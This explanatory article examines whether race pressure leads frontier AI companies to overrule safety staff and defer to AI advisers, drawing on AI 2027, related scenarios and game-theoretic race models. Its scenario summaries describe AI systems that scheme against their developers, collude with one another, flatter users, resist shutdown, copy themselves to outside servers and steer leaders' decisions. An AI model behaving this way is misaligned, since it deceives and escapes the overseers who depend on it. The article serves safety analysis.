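# Race pressure and deference to AI inside frontier AI developers

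## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they employ safety staff to find and reduce the dangers those models pose. Many accounts of how advanced AI could go wrong depend on a decision inside one of these companies. The safety staff find signs that the company's best model is pursuing goals the company did not intend, and they ask the leaders to stop using it until they know more. A rival is months behind (two months in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues). By then, the model is also the company's best adviser. The leaders fear that stopping would give the rival the lead, so they overrule the safety staff and keep the model running, partly on its own advice.

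The story combines several separate claims into what reads as a single event, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

### Who can stop a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. California's SB 53, a statute on the safety of very large models, defines the term more precisely. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. A "large" frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, is one with annual gross revenues above $500 million. Because the statute's threshold is based on computing power rather than on how capable a model is compared with others, a company can meet the legal definition and still trail well behind the leaders.

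A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or using a model, by one company or by several together. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that require them to add safeguards, delay or stop, and often who makes that decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) also described a board safety committee with the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Some of these arrangements may have changed since. Constantin (2026)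 reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Staff can sometimes stop work directly, within limits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a model's activity if an alert suggests a serious security violation and they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule applies to the affected activity, a much narrower matter than whether to continue building the model.

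Anthropic requires more approvals when it goes ahead partly because its model would add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must then both approve, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. A government can also order a company to stop, or pressure it to continue.

For the most part, then, safety staff advise. Overruling them takes no dramatic act, since a chief executive only has to decline a recommendation.

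### What misalignment means

A misaligned model pursues goals other than those its developer intended. Because developers cannot specify a model's goals directly, they train it by rewarding outputs that score well. A model that has learned to look good to its graders may pass the same tests as one that has learned what the graders wanted. Safety staff who suspect misalignment will therefore often have to argue from circumstantial evidence.

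Some of the evidence used to judge an AI system's safety may come from the system itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an entry for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, deliberately or inadvertently, carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this problem to appear first inside major AI companies, where a model may have the opportunity to manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

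An AI without hostile goals is not necessarily a good adviser. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets two conditions for trusting AI with the largest decisions. The AI must not be scheming against people, and it must do good work on confusing questions where nobody can readily check the answer and feedback is poor or absent. Whether to pause is one such question.

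### Delegation, advice and handover

Delegation means giving an AI a task while people keep both the power and the ability to check and reverse the result. Deference means acting on an AI's judgement without an independent human judgement strong enough to overturn it. People can have the power without the ability, as when an executive has the authority to reject a plan but cannot tell whether it is a bad one.

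Discussions of AI inside companies often run together three arrangements that a family with a house and some savings would easily keep apart.

- **Delegating research tasks.** The family gives an accountant a box of receipts to add up, and anyone who doubts the total can redo the sum. A frontier developer does the same when it has a model write code or run an experiment.
- **Relying on strategic advice.** The family asks the accountant whether to sell the house this year. They remain free to refuse, but if none of them understands the housing market, the accountant's opinion will probably settle the matter. Strategic advice in a company concerns what the organisation should do, such as whether to pause, release, merge or negotiate.
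- **Formally handing over decisions.** The family signs a power of attorney, and the accountant can now sell the house without asking. A company would do the equivalent if it adopted a rule that let an AI approve releases.

The claim about race pressure mainly concerns strategic advice. In the scenario it describes, leaders keep their positions and still sign off on decisions, but they lose any independent basis for saying no. The same can happen with research tasks once a model produces more work than people can check, but a company whose AI does most of its research has not necessarily let AI choose its strategy. Redwood Research uses "deferring to AIs" much more broadly, to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Its essay also allows for deference in only some areas, and for people keeping the strategic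 choices while AIs do the rest.

Writers also use the term "handoff", usually to mean a transfer of power across a whole society. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) uses it for a future in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Such a future could come about through a formal decision or gradually, without one. One company's reliance on an AI adviser is at most a small part of it.

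### Race pressure and the lead

Race pressure is the belief that time spent on caution will let a rival take or extend a lead, together with the behaviour this belief produces. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. If a company is two months ahead and pauses for one month while its rival continues at the same speed, its lead shrinks to one month. A leader can therefore weigh the time it would lose by pausing against what its safety staff expect to learn.

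The belief matters whether or not it is true. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, an article from September 2026, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, stating it plainly: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. People at the front of the race evidently draw different conclusions from it.

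A conscientious company could feel race pressure without being greedy or vain. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Neither text commits its company to overruling anyone, but both make a rival's conduct a legitimate reason in a safety decision, and a leader who wanted to press on could appeal to it.

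### The five links

Taken apart, the claim is a chain of five links:

1. Rivals are close, or the company's leaders believe that they are.
2. The leaders therefore think slow human deliberation unaffordable.
3. They overrule the safety staff who ask for it.
4. They do so on grounds that AI supplied.
5. Competition drives this deference, and not convenience, habit or the AI's real merit as an adviser.

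Any step in this causal chain can fail. A company with a close rival may still have time to deliberate, since it can use part of its lead for a short pause or seek an agreement under which both sides slow down. Leaders who feel hurried may still give way to their safety staff, or may persuade them. Chief executives also overruled cautious colleagues long before they had AI to consult. If the leaders in the story had already made up their minds and asked the model only for arguments to show the board, then AI supplied the wording of the decision but did not help cause it.

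The AI could also advise a company to slow down. *AI 2027* and similar stories need a model that favours pressing on, or at least plays down the danger. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a short essay on what might follow a transfer of control, starts from the guess that AIs that shared human values would fear the speed of progress, much as the people before them had, and might be better at negotiating a slowdown. In that case, a company that deferred to its AI would pause sooner. Deference therefore doesn't guarantee haste, and the claim requires both.

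A story with five links is also less likely than any one of its links. If each link were, for illustration, 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole story would have about a one in three chance of being true. The parts can still matter on their own. For example, a company that overrules its safety staff for fear of a rival has a problem even if no AI advised it.

### Other reasons to defer

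Leaders might come to depend on AI advice even if they had no rivals. One reason is that relying on it is convenient and becomes a habit. City AM's *Can AI replace the boardroom?* describes executives in ordinary businesses who hand strategic thinking to software "slowly, incrementally, unintentionally", encouraged by a polished interface, a confident recommendation and their own tiredness. They never decide to trust the software, but they stop doing the work that would let them disagree with it. This could happen to a chief executive with no competitors as easily as to one in a race.

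The AI may also deserve the trust. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could surpass people in virtue, in intellect and in how quickly they handle hard decisions. Before trusting them, however, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that they are not scheming, success in lower-stakes work such as running a company, and a period in which people still make the great decisions in consultation with AI. A leader who followed an AI adviser tested in this way would be acting sensibly, and it would be a mistake to call this a symptom of racing. Such testing is difficult because a good record on decisions whose results appear within weeks may not show much about the quality of advice on whether to pause, a decision whose results may come late and happen only once.

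Competition and merit are hard to separate as reasons to defer to AI, because each strengthens the other. Redwood Research holds that avoiding deference becomes "increasingly uncompetitive" as AI systems grow more capable. On this view, human deliberation looks slow next to a capable AI, and that slowness is a greater disadvantage when a company has a rival. Speed, one of the merits that Bentham's Bulldog lists, matters most to a company that is short of time.

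One way to separate these explanations is to ask whether the leaders would still act on the AI's advice if they had no rival. If competition drives the deference, leaders with a comfortable lead should make more room for human review and cut it back as the lead shrinks. If habit drives it, they should rely on the AI about as much whatever the rival does. If the AI's merit drives it, they should follow the AI where its record is good and question it elsewhere. The cause also determines which remedy could work. An agreement between rivals would relieve race pressure but do little about habit. To counter habit, a company would need rules that require people to form their own view before they see the AI's.

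### What each kind of evidence can show

Written scenarios can show that the five links form a coherent sequence and reveal assumptions that a summary hides, but they cannot show that any link holds, because the writer chooses what happens. Formal models of races are stricter, deriving the conditions under which the disadvantages of pausing outweigh the benefits. Those conditions bear on whether developers can take time to deliberate and whether competition alone could produce deference. The results depend on the payoffs and probabilities that the modeller puts in.

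Exercises in which people play the leaders of rival companies or states can show how players treat warnings when they believe a competitor is close. This gives some evidence about how much leaders feel they lose by deliberating and about when they overrule safety staff, though the organisers set the size of the lead and nobody's company is at stake. Experiments on advice can help show whether AI can supply the grounds for a decision. By changing one condition at a time, such as the time allowed or the quality of the advice, they can also help separate the effects of competition from other explanations. Their subjects are seldom the heads of frontier developers.

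Measurements of rivals' capabilities can show whether the rivals are close, but not what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is close will feel the same pressure as one who is right.

The conduct of frontier developers is the only evidence that involves the real people and the real stakes. It can show whether companies pause, whether they override objections and how much work they leave to AI. Motives are harder to see from outside, and public statements are a doubtful guide to them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, spoke of a long history of technology companies saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. To establish that AI advice changed a decision, an outsider would need to know what the leaders asked the model, what it answered and what they had planned to do beforehand.

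## Scenarios in which a racing company trusts its AI over its safety staff

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of the near future published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In October 2027 it splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, depending on how a committee votes on a model that may be working against its makers. *AI 2027* shows who argues for what at each step, so readers can look for the point at which the arguments start coming from AI.

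### The vote to keep Agent-4

In the AI 2027 scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, at about 50 times the speed of human thought. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also controls much of the company's daily operations and maintains its cybersecurity. The human staff can barely keep up, and AI 2027 compares their relationship with the AIs to the board of directors' relationship with OpenBrain.

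Agent-3, an older model that helps to test Agent-4, finds several anomalies. Any one of them could be a quirk, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. The safety staff circulate a memo and, in a series of tense meetings, ask the leaders to shelve Agent-4 until the staff finish more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and a pause by OpenBrain alone might give China the lead.

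In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which also worries about the power of a single company, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The safety staff tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on Agent-4. They argue that AI could take control if the company keeps trusting the model and it proves to be misaligned.

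Executives and less worried researchers reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still two months behind. They argue that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they regard both as extreme and unlikely. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company carries on at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The retraining removes the warning signs without fixing the problem, and the leaders are too easily convinced that they have dealt with it.

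Nobody in these scenes quotes Agent-4's opinion. People give their own reasons, which could come up in a dispute over any risky product when a competitor is close behind.

The arguments for continuing are weaker than the vote suggests. A treaty is less remote than the committee is told. China approached American diplomats in August, without result, and by October it has joined other governments in calling for a pause. The safety staff ask for a halt with no end date, so nobody can weigh the delay against the company's two-month lead. Some of the employees most likely to object had already lost their jobs or influence in May, when the government required security clearances and others feared that people sympathetic to AI safety would become whistleblowers.

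### When the AI starts to advise

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain begins to use Agent-3 for strategic advice in June 2027, such as how to allocate resources and manage its relationship with the government. The company is sceptical at first, but becomes less so as Agent-3 builds up a good record on short-term decisions. Agent-3 also tends to flatter its users, which makes it less helpful on decisions whose effects are hard to judge, such as whether to pause.

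In the other passage, staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race. Agent-3 concedes that there are some serious theoretical concerns but says current methods seem to be working well so far, an answer that sounds sober to people who already believe it. The executives who call the evidence inconclusive in October could have gained some of their confidence this way, though AI 2027 never makes that connection.

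After the vote, the AI's influence grows quickly. In November OpenBrain deploys Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve its own ends and which handles office politics better than any group of people. Agent-5 shows the committee what it could do with more autonomy, including running power plants, developing profitable products and winning the arms race with China. The committee is jubilant and agrees to give it more. In the scenario, the committee isn't hard to persuade, because it had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

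DeepCent has now slipped to three months behind, and the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. He fears both American power and what his own safety researchers tell him. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. A month earlier, the argument against pausing was that the lead was too short to risk. Now that the lead is growing, the argument is that it is too promising to give up, so the size of the lead cannot be the deciding factor. Humans make the argument here too, although Agent-5 has just encouraged them to expect a decisive victory.

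Executives make the case for racing in October, and only later do the AIs make it themselves. Within a few months Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and it arguably plays down the case for anything against its interests. People who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do, which is the story's clearest example of competition producing deference. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

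In this scenario, the leaders first vote to overrule their safety staff and only later come to depend on AI advice. The vote leads to that dependence because it leaves a misaligned model in place to design the AI adviser. Saying that the company trusted its AI over its staff merges these two events.

### The same pressure and the opposite vote

The slowdown ending has the same memo, two-month gap and arguments on both sides as the race ending. The vote is again 6–4, but this time in favor of slowing down, so two of the ten members have switched sides. *AI 2027* attributes the switch to immense public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, though the public anger and the warnings were also present in the race ending.

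In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside experts, who help find enough evidence to shut it down. The pause erodes OpenBrain's lead. The company spends October training a less capable model, Safer-1, which speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up.

The Defense Production Act, a law that lets the American government direct private industry, rescues OpenBrain. The President uses it to shut down the most advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and it slowly pulls ahead again. The executives who opposed a slowdown are right that it would hurt OpenBrain's position, since it uses up the whole lead. But the loss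 is temporary, because the government uses a power that no company has.

Leaders come to rely on AI in this ending too. By February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by a later model, Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. It lays out three strategies: do nothing and let China overtake, race for a decisive victory, or make a deal that avoids war and leaves more time. Safer-3 believes it could reduce the remaining risks if it had more leeway to proceed cautiously. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race, rejecting the slower course Safer-3 had offered.

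Two months later, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than any human. The safety staff know they have one chance to find out whether it is misaligned. AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case, the document that argues a system is safe enough to use. Some of the staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

This scene matches the claim about race pressure better than the famous vote does. With a rival close, the leaders think they cannot wait, and they rely on documents written by AIs to overrule people who ask them to wait. The scene belongs to the ending that was meant to be more hopeful. Safer-4 turns out to have the goals its developers intended, but the leaders could not have known that when they went ahead.

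### Three American companies a month apart

OpenBrain has no close American competitor in either ending. Steven Veld changed that in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. In his scenario, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail OpenBrain by one month, and DeepCent trails by more than six. Veld also assumes that the misaligned model resists being shut down, that aligning AI is slightly easier and that the American government is somewhat more competent.

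Close competition at first works against caution, without any AI having to recommend taking risks. Some executives want to give engineers more time before releasing a new generation of models. Others answer that the company that moves first will win the revenue and investment, and they prevail. Software altered by a NeuroMorph model then causes the deaths of four hospital patients. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. It cannot rule out that the retrained successor is still misaligned, but puts it to work inside the company because OpenBrain is pulling further ahead.

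In October the memo about Agent-4 leaks, as before. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to evaluate each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but government experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The White House fears losing to China, but it reasons that neither country would win if a misaligned AI prevailed, so it orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

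Part of the explanation is who decides. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders sit on the committee that votes, whereas here the President acts on a report from outside the company. Close competition also helps, because Elara-3 is only a little less capable and the government can stop one American model and continue with another. The President can use a rival one month behind as a replacement, while OpenBrain's executives see it as a threat. Competition can therefore increase the pressure on each company while reducing how much a government with authority over all of them loses by pausing one.

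In Beijing, DeepCent has secretly obtained a copy of Agent-4 and must also decide whether to keep using it. Its researchers rely heavily on their own model, Deep-1, to interpret the American test results and make that decision. Deep-1 is also misaligned and is working with Agent-4, and it encourages them to doubt the results. Chinese leaders are receptive because they already believe that the United States wants to dominate the world. DeepCent still freezes Agent-4 because it fears sabotage, but it keeps Deep-1, which is now nearly as capable.

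Of all these stories, this one most clearly shows an AI supplying the reasons for a decision as it is made. Yet Veld does not say that the researchers consult Deep-1 because they are short of time. Deep-1 already handles security, writes the training code and chooses the experiments, so habit would explain why they ask it about the test results just as well as race pressure does.

By December the United States has regained a narrow lead, and other countries are threatening attacks to halt its progress. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to negotiate. Their deference to the AI leads to a treaty that shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing for several months.

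### A chief executive with reasons of his own

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, October 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they want, though nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. In this scenario, OpenBrain has a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive.

In July 2027 he already uses Agent-3 as a "sounding board for company policy". He has private access to a version that never refuses requests and keeps no record of the conversation. He fears that the government will soon recognize AI's importance and push him aside, and he wonders whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to himself. He discusses the idea with Agent-3 and becomes increasingly convinced that it would work. He could not have asked his engineers, because the request might have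 sounded like treason.

Officials at his weekly government briefings are calling for more oversight. He tries to hold them off by talking about slowing progress and the race with China. The argument about China reappears in 2028, when OpenBrain's committee, influenced by its AI, lobbies for all American computing power to go to a single project to keep the lead. The heads of rival companies suspect that the model has hidden loyalties. The government dismisses their concerns, partly because it considers it unthinkable not to use the most powerful AI in a tight race.

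The chief executive in this story feels little race pressure himself. He leads his American competitors by three to six months and cites the race to keep others from interfering. To an outsider, he would sound the same as an executive who was truly afraid of losing. His AI adviser also works differently from the one in the committee story. It makes arguing with his safety staff unnecessary, rather than helping him win the argument.

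Members of the AI Futures Project estimate that, if AI itself does not take over, there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. They add that a successful plot would look the same from outside as one in which the AI was exploiting the executive and would later turn on him, so he would need to be unreasonably sure of its loyalty. They also think such a plot is less likely if alignment is hard enough to require a government-led slowdown, since officials would then be watching the company closely.

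### Rivalry without deference, and deference without rivalry

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or several control it. Each scenario has two endings. Competition and deference to AI often occur without each other in these scenarios.

"Take-off" is the scenario closest in plot to *AI 2027*. At FrontierAI, the leading American company, a small team becomes uneasy because the models behave suspiciously well. Executives dismiss the concern, saying that the systems are working and progress is accelerating. Researchers who ask questions then receive poor performance reviews, subtle demotions and delays to their security clearances. The following year, the chief executive begins consulting the company's AI, Pantheon, about strategy, which makes his colleagues wonder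 who is in charge. When the President asks him to release Pantheon to the public, he resists until Pantheon convinces him. Again, people overrule the safety staff, and the AI gives its advice later, on other matters.

One of the assumptions CFG lists for "Take-off" is that the race overrides safety concerns, so any delay that might give a rival a six-month advantage is unacceptable. The executives' dismissal of the warning follows from that assumption.

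"Diplomacy" also has rival companies and a rival superpower, but its most cautious company, EthosAI, listens to its safety staff. A FrontierAI model first causes a public scare by copying itself to outside servers and stealing about $140,000 before the authorities stop it. Then, in February 2029, EthosAI's safety staff conclude that one successful attempt to bypass their safeguards could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Their filters detect 95 per cent of such attempts, which is not enough. EthosAI accepts the finding and asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally.

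The President's advisers split between those who fear AI most and those who fear China most. He and his Chinese counterpart agree to a partial pause, in which both countries continue development but forbid their companies to release more capable models. Fear of the rival therefore limits the pause but does not prevent it, and no AI advises anyone on the decision. Unlike OpenBrain's safety staff, EthosAI asks for a halt that binds everyone. Such a halt would not give a competitor the lead, so the main argument against the memo would not have applied.

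In "Arms race", China proposes a pause on military AI in 2028, and the United States refuses because it could not verify that China was complying, a reasonable objection that people reach on their own. People defer to AI only in the ending where war breaks out, when fighting moves so fast that commanders leave more and more decisions to it.

"Big AI" has an ending in which five American companies dominate the market and are rumoured to have quietly agreed not to compete with one another. AI systems manage legal review, staffing and product strategy inside these companies. The companies have little race pressure left, but they still hand over a good deal of judgement to AI because it is efficient.

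### How the authors wrote the stories and what they have revised

The *AI 2027* team wrote their scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped it and started over several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same branching point. They recommend neither ending as a plan, but they think the committee's vote to slow down was the better choice.

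The supporting research for AI 2027 covers computing power, timelines, the speed of progress, security and the goals that AIs might acquire. It includes no comparable study of how a board or committee responds to a warning, so the vote at the centre of the plot has less research behind it than the number of chips in OpenBrain's data centres. AI 2027 does not treat a two-month gap as settling the matter, since the same ten people decide differently in its two endings.

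Agreement between the scenarios adds less support than it might seem to. Veld and Kastner both worked with the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland helped choose the events in Veld's story. "Take-off" also shares small details with *AI 2027*. In both, for example, researchers propose an idea and learn that the AIs have already tested it. These writers probably read and talked to many of the same people.

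Kokotajlo has done a rough check of two of the plot's assumptions by polling an audience of about a hundred people. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, reports that some 40 per cent of them came from frontier AI companies. He asked for a show of hands on how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead. That implies a pause of about a month, which is more than OpenBrain allows in the race ending and less than it spends in the slowdown. The audience was guessing how other people would act, but many of them worked at frontier AI companies themselves.

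The scenario's dates have changed more than its events. The authors' most likely year for the arrival of AI that can match people across the board was 2027, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By January 2026, according to *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* from Croatia's tportal, they expected AI to program fully autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to arrive in about 2034. The next month Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. None of this tests the October vote, because the predictions they graded concern 2025.

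The story depends mainly on how fast AI improves once it automates its own research, so later dates alone would not undo it. A slower rate of improvement would matter more. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 per cent of the predicted rate, going from automated programming to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of fitting within a single year. With that much time, a committee could order tests and wait for the results, which OpenBrain's committee felt unable to do.

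The team's next long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes what they think should happen; they say it is not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan also requires companies to give the public access to advanced models that they now keep for internal use. "We predict that the companies won't like it," Kokotajlo said (*Washington Post*, quoted in tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*). He expects an American president to panic about AI one day and hopes that the plan will be familiar by then. Like the slowdown ending and Veld's story, the plan relies on governments to slow AI development, rather than on a leading company to pause alone and stay ahead.

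### Objections to the plot

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. Its authors would not dispute that it is fiction. They describe the scenario as one of many possible futures, and say they made it concrete so that others could check it later and write competing versions. Their grading exercise gives that defence some support where the technology is concerned.

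Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management specialist whom tportal also quotes, argued more specifically in January 2026 that AI performs unevenly and would need many more practical skills to cope with the real world, and that inertia in society slows deep change. AI 2027 partly accepted this when it lengthened its forecasts, although progress recorded by July 2026 suggests it lengthened them slightly too much. Inertia in society would also make a pause more feasible in the scenario, because if powerful AI takes years to change an economy or an army, getting it two months after a rival does little harm. But inertia inside a company favours whatever system is already running, which in October 2027 is Agent-4.

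A related view is that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies. Its best-known statement, *AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, replied for the AI Futures Project in July 2025 with the essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The dispute matters to the committee's choice because its members treat two months as the difference between controlling the future and losing it. On the gradual view, the committee has misjudged the stakes, and this would be a human mistake that its members could have made without bad advice from an AI.

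One reader asked why Agent-4 stays so passive while the committee debates its fate. Both factions presumably have access to it, so it could give more help to the side that wants to continue. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the team had received. He answered that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at corporate politics, and that no player in the team's exercises had tried this. He added that if Agent-4 could sway the vote, events would follow the race ending, so the objection would count mainly against the slowdown ending.

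That reply keeps the story consistent but makes it somewhat less clear. In the text, people supply the arguments for the 6–4 vote. The author allows a reading in which some of those people may have prepared their arguments with help from the model under discussion, and no one in the room, perhaps including the speakers, could tell how much of the case came from the model.

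## Theory: when a pause looks too costly, and how AI advice can tip the choice

Because its committee votes to slow down in one ending and to keep racing in the other, *AI 2027* cannot show how short a lead must be before the risk of losing it outweighs the benefits of caution. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can give an answer once someone assigns values to winning, losing and disaster. Most models of AI races treat each company as a single decision-maker with no advisers, but they can still explain why leaders might refuse a pause. A simple calculation then shows how far an AI adviser would have to skew the leaders' estimates to change their decision.

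### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

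A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but its AI also becomes more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity, e, between the two teams removes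 the danger. Raising µ also reduces it, because lowering safety helps a team less when winning depends more on capability.

Frontier developers know a good deal about one another, so the version with public information is more relevant. In that version, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the runner-up to gamble on overtaking it. That level is the capability gap between them divided by e, the degree of enmity, so it rises with the lead and falls with hostility. At maximum enmity, where e is 1, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the same gap allows a level of 0.6, because the runner-up would rather see the leader succeed than take a reckless risk to beat it.

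Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows either one's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams skimp on safety in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

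The result about information depends on the strong assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) assumed instead that an advantage only improves a competitor's chances. They call a race decisive when small advantages bring large chances of victory, and they found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Competitors who learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut corners. On balance, openness adds to the danger only when the race is highly decisive. Leaders who believe a gap of a few weeks will decide the race are assuming that it is highly decisive, and they could be wrong even if they have measured the gap correctly.

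### More firms, the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. The paper assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. Each firm must divide limited money and computing power between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to win but leaves less for safety.

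Suppose the industry has a fixed total budget. When more firms share it, each spends a larger fraction of its portion on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe, even though no firm has become more tolerant of risk.

The model also predicts that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but firms still race. Dziuda explained why in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. For this reason, a chief executive could believe everything in the safety staff's memo and still overrule them.

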